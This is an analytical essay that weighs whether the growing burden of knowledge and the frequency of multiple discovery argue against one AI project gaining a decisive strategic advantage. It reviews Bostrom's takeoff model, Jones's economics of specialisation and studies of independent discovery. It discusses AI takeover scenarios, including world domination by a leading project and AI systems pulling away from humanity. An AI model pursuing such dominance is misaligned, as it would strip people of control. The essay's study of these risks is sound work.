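# Does the growing burden of knowledge argue against a single AI gaining a decisive advantage?

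## The argument and its terms

Some writers expect that one AI system could improve so quickly that it, or the organisation running it, could impose its will on everyone else. Others think this very unlikely, partly because of how research works. Science and engineering have grown too large for any one person to know. New results mostly come from teams of specialists, and once a result is within reach, several teams often arrive at it at about the same time. If the same holds for AI systems and whatever they invent, no single system should be able to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

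The answer depends largely on what counts as leaving the rest of the world behind. The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the debate that followed it.

### Takeoff, decisive strategic advantage, singleton

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom says it starts at the "human baseline", which is what a representative adult can do with the information and tools available in a developed country, and ends at a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thinks a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than the others.

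*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's definition of a *decisive strategic advantage* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, so an extremely capable AI would not have it if its rivals were nearly as good. An AI could also have the advantage and not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may, he thinks, have been able to dominate the world by force. One reader of Grace's summary doubted that the United States could have done so, arguing that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities to atomic bombs would not have crippled it.

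A holder who did use the advantage could found a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. Some of these could come about without any AI project winning a race. Bostrom thought a singleton of some sort more likely than not in the long run, partly because human societies have kept merging into larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies. So a person can accept the argument from the growth of knowledge and still expect a singleton, because the argument applies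 only to the route in which one AI project gets far ahead of the others.

That route is a *unipolar* takeoff, in which one actor leaves all the others behind. In a *distributed* takeoff, many actors advance close together. *The polarity problem* uses "multipolar" as the opposite of "unipolar", while Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, contrasts individual with collective takeoff. A distributed takeoff may still go badly for people. Sotala describes a community of AI systems that at first trade with humans, later trade only with each other, and then pull away from humanity as a group.

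### Why the first project might win

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the time separating the leading projects. (A *project* is an organisation that builds AI under one chain of command, such as a company or a state programme.) *The polarity problem* makes a similar comparison, between how fast a first power-seeking AI gathers power and how far its rivals lag behind it. Bostrom takes a lag of a few months to a few years as typical, based on past technology races. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before any other has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible for takeoffs of intermediate length.

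Projects that go through takeoff at the same time can still be far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the next project. A project takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point past which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

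Behind the example is a feedback loop, which Bostrom writes as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort going into the system. It comes from the project's staff, the outside world and, increasingly, the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover is the point past which the system contributes more optimisation power than the other two sources combined, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months takes only 7.5 months to double after the crossover. Within 17.9 months of the crossover, its capability has grown a thousandfold. A rival on the same curve, six months behind, would by then have a little under four times the capability it had at its own crossover.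 It would still be six months behind, but the leader would be more than two hundred times as capable.

Bostrom offers these numbers as illustrations. He expects the first project to gain a decisive advantage if the takeoff is fast and the contenders have not joined forces. He considers the same outcome a serious possibility in a moderate takeoff, because progress accelerates after the crossover.

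### The argument in four premises

The argument from the growth of knowledge gives a reason to doubt that any project could get so far in front. In numbered form it runs:

1. The knowledge needed at the frontier of research outgrows what one mind can learn, so innovation needs many specialists.
2. Several groups tend to make the same important discovery at about the same time.
3. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an agent must either out-innovate the rest of the world across many fields or keep a decisive discovery secret.
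4. AI systems face the same limits as human researchers.

Conclusion: a single agent is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

People tend to make only parts of this argument. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a version common in conversation, which holds that sudden technological jumps are very rare, that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that coalitions will form to counterbalance any front-runner. This version is mostly premise 3 and doesn't mention specialists. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* starts instead from the claim that knowledge is not fungible, so having a lot of it in one field does not make up for lacking it in another. The article predicts that there will be many AIs with different strengths and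 weaknesses, none of them able to take over the world.

The best-known statement of Premise 1 comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, who uses the term *burden of knowledge* for the growing amount a newcomer must learn before being able to add to a field. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones 2009) connects this burden with longer education, narrower expertise and a greater reliance on teamwork. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the shape of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked with different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work out its double-helix structure.

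Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key, illustrates premise 2. Academic researchers discovered two of its central methods in 1976 and 1978. It later emerged that cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency had known both since the early 1970s. By keeping them secret, the agency stayed a few years ahead. Cases like this are called *multiple discoveries*, or "multiples".

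Premise 3 is about scale. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, observed that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that domination might require a smaller increase, because a project could aim at a narrower target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

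The reply answers that objection on its own terms, but the premise can still be disputed, because an agent might be able to gain power with far less than the world's output. Bostrom's crossover, for example, compares the system's own effort only with the outside effort that goes into improving that system, which may be a small part of the world's research. A project could therefore pass the crossover while everyone else was still producing far more innovation. A defender of premise 3 has to argue that the project could not yet dominate at that point, and that the rest of the world would keep advancing fast enough to prevent it from doing so later. Grace gives the last point some support. She notes that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate.

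Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that findings about groups of human researchers carry over to AI agents. Hard problems, they say, have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably identify these in advance. A diverse group tries several approaches and keeps unfashionable ones alive, whereas a lone investigator, however brilliant, may settle too early on the wrong one. Because this depends on the structure of the problems, they see no reason why it should hold only for human brains. Their reasoning supports premise 4. A machine might escape Jones's burden, which limits how much one mind can learn, simply by reading everything, but that would not obviously remove the limits on how one mind searches.

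### Why premises 1 and 2 need each other

Premise 1 could be true without premise 2, and vice versa. Premise 1 means that no single mind is enough, while premise 2 means that no lead lasts. They are easy to confuse because both make research look like the work of many people.

Suppose a state gathered the best specialists in every field into one secret laboratory, and nobody outside ever came up with the same ideas. Each specialist would understand only a sliver of the work, as in premise 1, but the state could still build a lead and keep it for as long as its secrets held. If instead any gifted person could master all of science by the age of twenty-five, but each discovery followed so naturally from the last that dozens of people made it in the same year, nobody would need a colleague, but nobody would keep a lead for long either.

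The difference matters because premise 3 leaves an agent two ways to gain a decisive advantage. Without premise 2, a single secret weapon might be enough, however narrow its builders' expertise. Without premise 1, one system could in principle work at every frontier at once, and the argument would depend entirely on rivals rediscovering its results before it could use them. "At about the same time" would then have to mean a shorter time than the front-runner needs to turn a discovery into control. A two-year gap between two discoverers is brief by the standards of the history of science, but it is twice as long as the whole takeoff in Bostrom's example.

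Jones studied the burden of knowledge to find out whether innovation is getting harder and how that would affect economic growth, and the scholars who collected cases of multiple discovery wanted to understand how science advances. None of them asked whether one inventor, company or state could overpower the rest. That question belongs to a separate literature on AI and power, which includes Bostrom and Christiano. The inference relies on premise 4 to connect the two literatures, so a finding about human researchers can be sound without counting against anything in Bostrom's book. Singer and Garzino Demo apply research on human groups to AI, but they are concerned with scientific breakthroughs, not world domination, and the diverse team of AI agents they recommend could belong entirely to one company.

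## The burden of knowledge and the rise of research teams

Nobody is born knowing any science, and the amount a newcomer must learn before adding to it changes from one generation to the next. Jones built his theory on these two observations, first in a 2005 working paper and then in his 2009 article. The theory provides a mechanism for premise 1, and its predictions are specific enough to check against inventors' careers.

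### Jones's model

Jones pictures technical knowledge as a circle. Each person chooses a career once, at birth, and becomes either an ordinary worker or an innovator. An innovator picks a place on the circle and decides how wide a stretch to learn there. The cost of learning it is

E = (b × D)^ε

Here b is the breadth of the innovator's expertise, as a share of the circle, and D is the depth of knowledge, the amount there is to learn at each point before reaching the frontier. The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned. A generation that faces a larger D has to spend more on education or settle for a smaller b.

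Breadth is worth paying for because it makes people more inventive:

θ = X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

The innovator's productivity, θ (theta), is the rate at which their ideas raise the productivity of the whole economy. X is the economy's current level of productivity and also stands for the state of knowledge. Its exponent χ (chi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if the best ideas have already been found, which economists call "fishing out". L is the number of people in the same specialty, and σ (sigma) measures how much they duplicate one another's work. The last exponent, β (beta), measures how much breadth helps. Jones assumes it is positive because someone who knows more facts, theories and methods has more to build on.

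An innovator born at time τ (tau) chooses a specialty and a breadth that make lifetime income as large as possible:

lifetime income = ∫ θ(t) × M(t) × e^(−φ(t−τ)) dt − (b × D(τ))^ε

M is the size of the market for inventions, so θ × M is what the innovator can expect to earn at a given moment. The integral adds up these earnings from birth onwards. The term with φ (phi), the death rate, reduces each later year's earnings to account for the chance that the innovator dies before then. The final term is the cost of education.

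Crowding lowers income, so innovators spread out evenly and together cover the whole circle. They all spend the same share, β/ε, of their lifetime earnings on education. Since people can choose freely between careers, everyone in a generation has the same income, and therefore the same breadth.

Teams form because an idea may draw on a wider stretch of the circle than its inventor has learned. If the idea needs a stretch of width k and each person knows a stretch of width b, the team has k/b members, rounded up. For an idea that draws on 30% of the circle, an inventor who knows 30% can work alone, one who knows 10% needs two colleagues, and one who knows 5% needs five. Narrow training might also narrow the ideas people have. In a simple version of this case, Jones shows that teams still grow as long as the range of people's ideas shrinks more slowly than their expertise.

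More knowledge does not automatically mean narrower experts, because each generation is also richer than the last and buys more education. The outcome depends on which grows faster:

g_b = −(δ − 1/ε) × g

In this equation, g is the growth rate of the economy's productivity, g_b is the growth rate of breadth, and δ (delta) measures how fast depth grows relative to productivity. Expertise narrows only if δ is greater than 1/ε. With made-up values of 1 for δ and 2 for ε, breadth shrinks half as fast as productivity grows.

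The same term appears in the equation for long-run growth:

g = (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)) × g_L

where g_L is the growth rate of the population. The burden of knowledge enters through β(δ − 1/ε), and the larger this is, the slower the economy grows. With the made-up values above, a β of 1 and a χ of 0, growth is a third lower than it would be without the burden.

Jones draws six predictions from the model. The first three are about change over time and the others compare fields at a single time:

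1. Each generation of innovators gets more education than the one before.
2. Expertise becomes narrower, provided that δ is greater than 1/ε.
3. Teams become larger, on the same condition.
4. Innovators get the same amount of education in every field.
5. Expertise is narrower in fields where knowledge is deeper.
6. Teams are larger in those fields.

Prediction 4 is the surprising one, because nuclear engineering would seem to take longer to learn than furniture design. In the model, people keep entering a field until it pays no better than any other, so incomes are equal across fields, and people in every field spend the same share of their income on learning. Those in a deep field learn a smaller part of it. Jones gets the same result for time spent in training, using a version of the model in which education delays when people start earning.

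Prediction 1 is weaker evidence for the burden than it looks, because education in the model rises as a result of rising incomes and would rise even if the knowledge frontier did not advance. Longer training combined with narrower expertise is much harder to explain without a growing burden, because people who learn a smaller part of an unchanging body of knowledge should need less schooling.

### Tests on inventors

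Jones tested the predictions on 2.9 million American patents from 1963 to 1999. The 2.1 million from 1975 onwards include the inventors' names, so he could track individuals across patents.

The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period, an increase of about 17% per decade. Jones found this growth in all 36 technological categories and among all seven types of patent owner.

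He measured specialisation by how often an inventor's next patent fell in a different field. He counted only people who patented alone, because a team's patent doesn't show which member knows what. He also kept only pairs of patents applied for within three years of each other. The records stop in 1999, so later pairs are necessarily closer together, and people switch fields less often over short gaps. Including every pair could therefore have produced a false trend. On this measure, specialisation increased by about 6% per decade between 1975 and 1993. The chance of switching fell in 34 of the 36 categories, although the fall was statistically significant in only 20.

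The evidence on age is less secure. Patents do not give dates of birth, so Jones searched for inventors by name and postcode on a public-records website. It returned a unique match for 56,281 people, about 7.5% of American inventors. The sample was not random, because a patent includes the inventor's postcode only if the inventor has not yet signed the rights over to an employer or anyone else. Among inventors who first patented after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. This trend changed little after controlling for field, team size and patent ownership, but Jones found no trend among people who first patented after 35.

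The comparisons between fields also fit the model. In 30 of the 36 categories, inventors got their first patent at an average age of about 29, whether they worked on X-rays or on house fixtures. Restricting the sample to ages 25 to 35 makes these averages more similar, but Jones found that they were also similar with other age limits. Team size varied far more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

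Jones measured depth more directly by counting the patents that each patent cited, the patents that those cited, and so on back to 1975. Among patents with very large citation trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size went with roughly one extra inventor. The same increase added at most a tenth of a year to the age at first invention.

Jones found no clear trend in the time between an inventor's patents. If inventors patent as often as before but share each patent with more people, patents per inventor must fall. He thinks this roughly explains why patents per American research worker had halved since 1975. But team size in his data grew by 32%, which would lower patents per inventor by only about a quarter, or about half of that drop.

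### Teams across the sciences

The growth of teams goes well beyond patents. In 2007 Jones and two co-authors published a study of 19.9 million research articles and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, where people often work alone and need little equipment, the share of papers by teams rose from 19% to 57%. In the arts and humanities, however, single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

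*Scientific teams and institutional collaborations* reports a similar trend at 110 leading American research universities, where the average team grew by 50% between 1981 and 1999. All these figures predate generative AI, which may be changing how many people a project needs.

Papers by teams also attract more citations, and their advantage has grown. In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s a solo author was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By the late 1990s a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to collect at least a thousand citations. Teams have more members who might cite their own work, but excluding self-citations reduced the teams' citation advantage by only about 5% to 10%.

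Citations are an imperfect measure of what teams can do that individuals cannot. In mathematics, the citation advantage of teams shrank by about a third over the period, while the share of papers written by teams tripled. If mathematicians were teaming up only because joint papers were cited more, the citation advantage and the share of team papers should have moved together.

Great discoveries now also come later in life. Jones (2008) reports in *Age and Great Invention* that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors are much less productive in their early years than their counterparts were a century ago. They do not make up for this after middle age, so their productive years have become fewer. The change closely follows the age at which people finish their doctorates, as the theory predicts.

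### The release of Soviet mathematics

Trends like these cannot establish the cause, because many other things changed over the same decades. A better test would suddenly increase the stock of knowledge in some fields but not others, then compare how their teams changed. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to such a test in mathematics.

Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel, foreign publication and even access to foreign journals. Few Western researchers read Russian, and much Soviet work was unknown to them. In May 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had defeated him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor told him that mathematicians at home had done a lot of work on such problems. (The episode is awkward for premise 2, since it suggests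 that Western mathematicians had not reproduced much of this work by themselves.)

Soviet mathematics was stronger in some subfields than in others. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used this difference to compare the three subfields of theoretical mathematics with the highest ratio of Soviet to American papers (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three that had the lowest. The sample contained about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010. They left out every paper with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not produce the result.

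The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the Soviet-rich subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones. After allowing for fixed differences between subfields and for changes common to all of them, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that teams grew about 8% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. The gap between the two groups had been stable for two decades and began to widen only after 1990.

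Two further checks fit Jones's mechanism. Non-Soviet authors in the Soviet-rich subfields began to cite more Soviet work, and papers with larger teams accounted for most of the increase. Authors in those subfields also became more specialised. The number of topics an author covered in five years fell by 7% relative to authors in the Soviet-poor subfields. For the same individuals followed over time, the relative fall was only about 1%, which suggests that most of the narrowing came from a change in who was publishing. Jones's model predicts this, because people in it choose their expertise once, at the start of their careers. That one-time choice may also explain why the gap in team size took about eight years to become statistically significant, although such a long delay gives other influences more time to act.

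The most serious rival explanation is competition for jobs. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, and Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. This pressure might have led mathematicians to take on more joint projects to spread their risks. Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with journals based in Japan, which received no significant influx of Soviet mathematicians, and found an increase of about 7%. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), the published version, adds that the effect outside the United States did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived in a country. Competition may still have played a part, because mathematicians everywhere compete for places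 in the same journals.

By a rough calculation, the new knowledge accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-rich subfields (8 of 33 percentage points). This figure could be too low, since new knowledge may also have enlarged teams in the other subfields. It could be too high for sciences where expensive equipment matters more than in mathematics. Results that arrive all at once may also be harder to absorb than the same number arriving gradually, in which case ordinary growth in knowledge would have a smaller effect.

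The main comparison also involves only six subfields, so one unusual subfield could strongly affect the result. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 subfields by Soviet strength and looked for a steady increase along the ranking, they found no statistically significant effect, although they did find one in the Japanese journals. Still, this is the best evidence that new knowledge itself enlarges teams, and it suggests that the effect is real but moderate.

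### Other explanations for larger teams

If the burden of knowledge explains about a quarter of the growth of teams in one part of mathematics, other causes must explain much of the rest. Shared equipment is an obvious candidate in fields like physics, where particle accelerators take many people to run. But equipment cannot explain why teamwork has also increased in the social sciences and mathematics, or why teams of mathematicians grew faster in integral equations than in commutative algebra.

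Email and cheap travel have made collaboration easier in every field, including mathematics, and probably contributed a good deal to the general trend. They do not explain the Soviet result, because communication did not suddenly become easier in 1990 for the Soviet-rich subfields alone.

Customs about credit have also changed. Someone once thanked in a footnote may now be listed as a co-author, so author lists may have grown more than the teams doing the work. This could account for part of the increase in biomedicine and high-energy physics, where author lists can be very long. It is a poor explanation for the narrowing of expertise, because Jones measured that among people who patented alone.

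Funding rules and academic careers may also favour teams. A researcher who needs more publications to get a permanent post can spread the risk by joining several projects, and cautious funders may prefer large projects with predictable results. Some critics of the burden of knowledge argue that ageing researchers, larger teams and narrower careers are all symptoms of decaying academic institutions. If so, better institutions could reverse these trends, but they would not remove a burden that comes from knowledge itself. The patent data count against this as a complete explanation. Jones found that teams of inventors were growing in companies as well as in government and other settings, and company engineers do not depend on academic grant committees.

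Another objection is that new theories can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. By the fifteenth century, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe had built an elaborate system of circles upon circles to predict the movements of the planets. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, later astronomers could gradually stop learning the old system. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution might reduce D. But such complete replacements seem uncommon. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because it remains accurate for most purposes. The person who overturns a theory also usually has to master it first to show that the new one is better, so the benefit of having less to learn goes mainly to later generations.

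Critics also point out that people can use knowledge without learning it. A programmer who buys a laptop relies on decades of physics and chip design without studying either, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. This kind of specialisation speeds up research. This is a good objection to Jones's pessimism about growth, but it does not refute the first half of premise 1, since the critics assume that no single person could know everything that went into the laptop. It does weaken the step from premise 1 to the conclusion, because a project that can buy other people's expertise in the form of tools can draw on thousands of specialists without employing them.

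### Falling research productivity

People often mention the burden of knowledge together with the finding that research is producing less for the effort put in. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, makes the best-known case for this. It compares the growth rate of the economy, or of some measure such as the number of transistors on a chip, with the number of researchers behind it. The number of researchers had risen steeply while growth had not. Zender's online notes about the burden of knowledge give matching figures, that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s and that research productivity as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

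These figures measure the decline but don't identify its cause. In Jones's growth equation, research can become harder because expertise narrows (the term β(δ − 1/ε)) or because the easy discoveries have already been made (χ). Regulation, badly run institutions and delays in turning ideas into products could also lower measured research productivity. Larger teams alone would explain only a small part of the fall. If teams had grown by 17% per decade since the 1930s, the rate Jones found for patents, they would now be about four times as large, far short of the factor of 41. Narrower experts may also have fewer or less valuable ideas, but nobody has a good measure of how much that adds.

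Only the burden of knowledge is relevant to premise 1. If good ideas were running out but any able person could still learn all of science, research productivity would fall as Bloom and his co-authors describe, yet a lone genius would still need no colleagues. Their finding is therefore not evidence that innovation needs many specialists.

### Whether small teams make the breakthroughs

Premise 1 would be harder to defend if the most original work came from very small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) argued that it does in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. Their study was published in *Nature* in 2019 and became one of the most influential on scientific teams. According to The Scientist, the published version covered 42 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software products.

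They used an index that depends on how later authors cite a piece of work:

disruption = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper being scored but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means that later papers nearly always cite the paper instead of the work it built on. A score near −1 means that they nearly always cite it together with that work, which suggests that it developed an existing idea.

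Wu and colleagues give two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations as examples. Bak and colleagues introduced the idea of self-organised criticality, and most papers that cite theirs do not cite the earlier work it drew on. Davis and colleagues produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted long before, and papers that cite theirs nearly always cite the earlier work too. Their paper therefore has a low score, but the research won one of them a Nobel Prize, so a low score does not mean that the work was unimportant.

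As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell steadily, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Part of the difference in disruption arises because different people do different kinds of research, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject.

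Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the pattern in scientific papers comes largely from the index. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list lowers the score whatever the paper contains. Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both, and two cite only its references. The paper's score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Now suppose the paper had listed some extra references. Two of the first six papers cite one of these, as do ten other papers that don't cite the paper itself. The score is now (4 − 4)/20, or 0, although the discovery is the same.

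To correct for this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also devised an index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Across about 47 million publications, this index rose with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. It was also better at distinguishing recognised breakthroughs, such as prizewinning work, from ordinary papers.

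That last test is a little circular. Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same area and decade, so an index that favoured large teams for any reason would be better at picking out the winners. But the problem with reference lists is clear enough without that test, and the original result for scientific papers is no longer safe to rely on.

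Huang and Xie make no claim about patents or software, where Wu and colleagues found smaller declines. Longer reference lists may not explain the decline for patents, because Jones found that larger teams of inventors tended to cite fewer patents. The original pattern could therefore still hold for inventions, which may matter more than papers for premise 3.

Premise 1 can be true even if small teams produce the more disruptive inventions. Two inventors who build on a neglected result from thirty years ago still rely on the specialist who discovered it. Wu and colleagues also found that large teams often build later successes on successful work by small teams. A project would presumably need both stages to turn a new idea into power over the rest of the world.

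Another of Wu and colleagues' results fits the premise less well. Papers that combined ideas from very different fields became more common as teams grew to about eight or ten members, then less common, and the largest teams made fewer such combinations than people working alone. They suggest that distant ideas are more likely to come together within the experience of a few people than across a large group. If so, someone who could learn several fields properly would have an advantage that a team of specialists could not fully match.

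### How well the evidence supports premise 1

The first half of premise 1, that frontier knowledge has outgrown what one person can learn, is well supported. Solo inventors have become less likely to change fields, training takes longer, and mathematicians became more specialised after a sudden addition to what they needed to know. Each finding has other possible explanations, but no single alternative explains all three.

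The second half, that innovation needs many specialists, depends on what "many" means. The average American patent at the end of the 1990s had between two and three inventors, the average science paper had three or four authors, and theoretical mathematicians mostly worked alone or in pairs. Most other specialists contribute indirectly, through the results they publish and the tools they build. A front-runner would have access to these too, as long as people kept publishing the results and selling the tools.

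This makes premise 1 much stronger against a lone human genius than against an organisation. A large company or government can hire experts in every field, and in Jones's model innovators together cover the whole circle of knowledge, however narrowly each one specialises. Whether such a group counts as a single agent is a separate question, but nothing in the evidence on teams suggests a limit to how much of science one employer could bring together.

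The premise also depends on how humans learn. Jones notes that better education could in principle offset the growth of knowledge, although he expects physiological limits on how fast people can absorb it. In his model, if the cost of education rises slowly enough with the amount learned (ε ≤ β in his notation), nobody specializes, and every innovator learns the whole circle of knowledge and works alone. Jones sets this case aside as less interesting, which is reasonable in a study of human inventors. Premise 4 requires that the case not apply to AI systems.

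## How often separate groups make the same discovery

A large organisation can get around premise 1 by hiring specialists in every field, but it can't hire everyone who might have the same idea, so premise 2 is harder to get around. How much this protects the rest of the world depends on how often separate groups make the same discovery and how long the second group takes.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

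In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in or around 1611. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases. Merton (1963) adds in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that many people, including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, had independently noticed that separate people make the same discoveries.

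Such lists can't show how often multiple discovery happens, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. If science had produced 300 discoveries of similar importance, 261 multiples would be 87% of them, but they would be a negligible share of millions of research papers. The lists also leave out people who tried and failed. Merton points out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others were working on it, so we can't tell how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

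Counting the discoveries made only once would not fully solve the problem, because nobody has much reason to repeat a discovery once it is well known. A lone discoverer may have had several people close behind who stopped when they heard the news. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's argument that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are those with a single discoverer. Merton's evidence includes Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because any discovery with one discoverer can count as a multiple that publication cut short.

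Some entries also group discoveries made decades or centuries apart. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries later. They list the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel found in 1865 and three other botanists found 35 years later, in 1900.

### Rates among papers and patents

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that take a whole population of research and count the discoveries in it that more than one group made independently.

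In 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 16% said it had happened more than once. For 1.2%, it had already happened with their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was about half finished, and so puts the chance of being beaten at roughly 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once, which is plausible for a long career but not for a short one. The true rate may therefore have been somewhat higher, perhaps because people who are beaten often drop the project and no longer think of it as current.

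Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a shared database where structural biologists normally deposit the three-dimensional shape of each protein they work out. The database keeps each structure confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same one independently. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. This is the most reliable of the estimates because the database covers nearly the whole field, although Hill and Stein also counted teams that had worked on closely related proteins.

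Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, since a new word often meant that someone had brought in an idea from another field. Of 3,488 new words that later papers used again, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers may have had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2% or 3% is a more realistic estimate of how often separate groups introduced the same word.

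Bikard searched 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that later authors habitually cite side by side, and found 10,927. That is only one pair for every 2,700 papers, but a pair could qualify only if both papers had enough citations and enough of the citing articles were available in full. If one paper in a hundred could have qualified, the rate would be nearly four pairs per hundred eligible papers.

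Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

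This figure probably far understates how often people invent the same thing, because an interference happens only if both inventors apply for a patent. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about Bikard's method, several scientific teams can share the credit for a discovery, but technological inventors cannot. Structural biologists who finish second usually still publish, and they receive only about 20% fewer citations than the winners. An inventor who finishes second usually gets no patent and has little reason to apply after learning about the first.

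Clancy gets a much higher figure from applications that the patent office rejected because the invention was not new. Examiners used about 14% of a sample of American patents from 1999 to 2007 as grounds for rejecting at least one application filed between 2008 and 2017. Many of these applicants had claimed too much and could narrow their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections were fatal, so inventors may have repeated up to 8% of patented inventions within a decade, or about 0.8% a year. This estimate could be too low, because some people find the earlier patent and never apply, or too high, because others apply after adapting an invention they have read about.

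### Scientific communities that lost contact

All these studies are limited by the fact that researchers tend to stop looking for something once they hear that someone has found it. Periods when two scientific communities lost contact provide better evidence of what happens when researchers do not hear about each other's discoveries.

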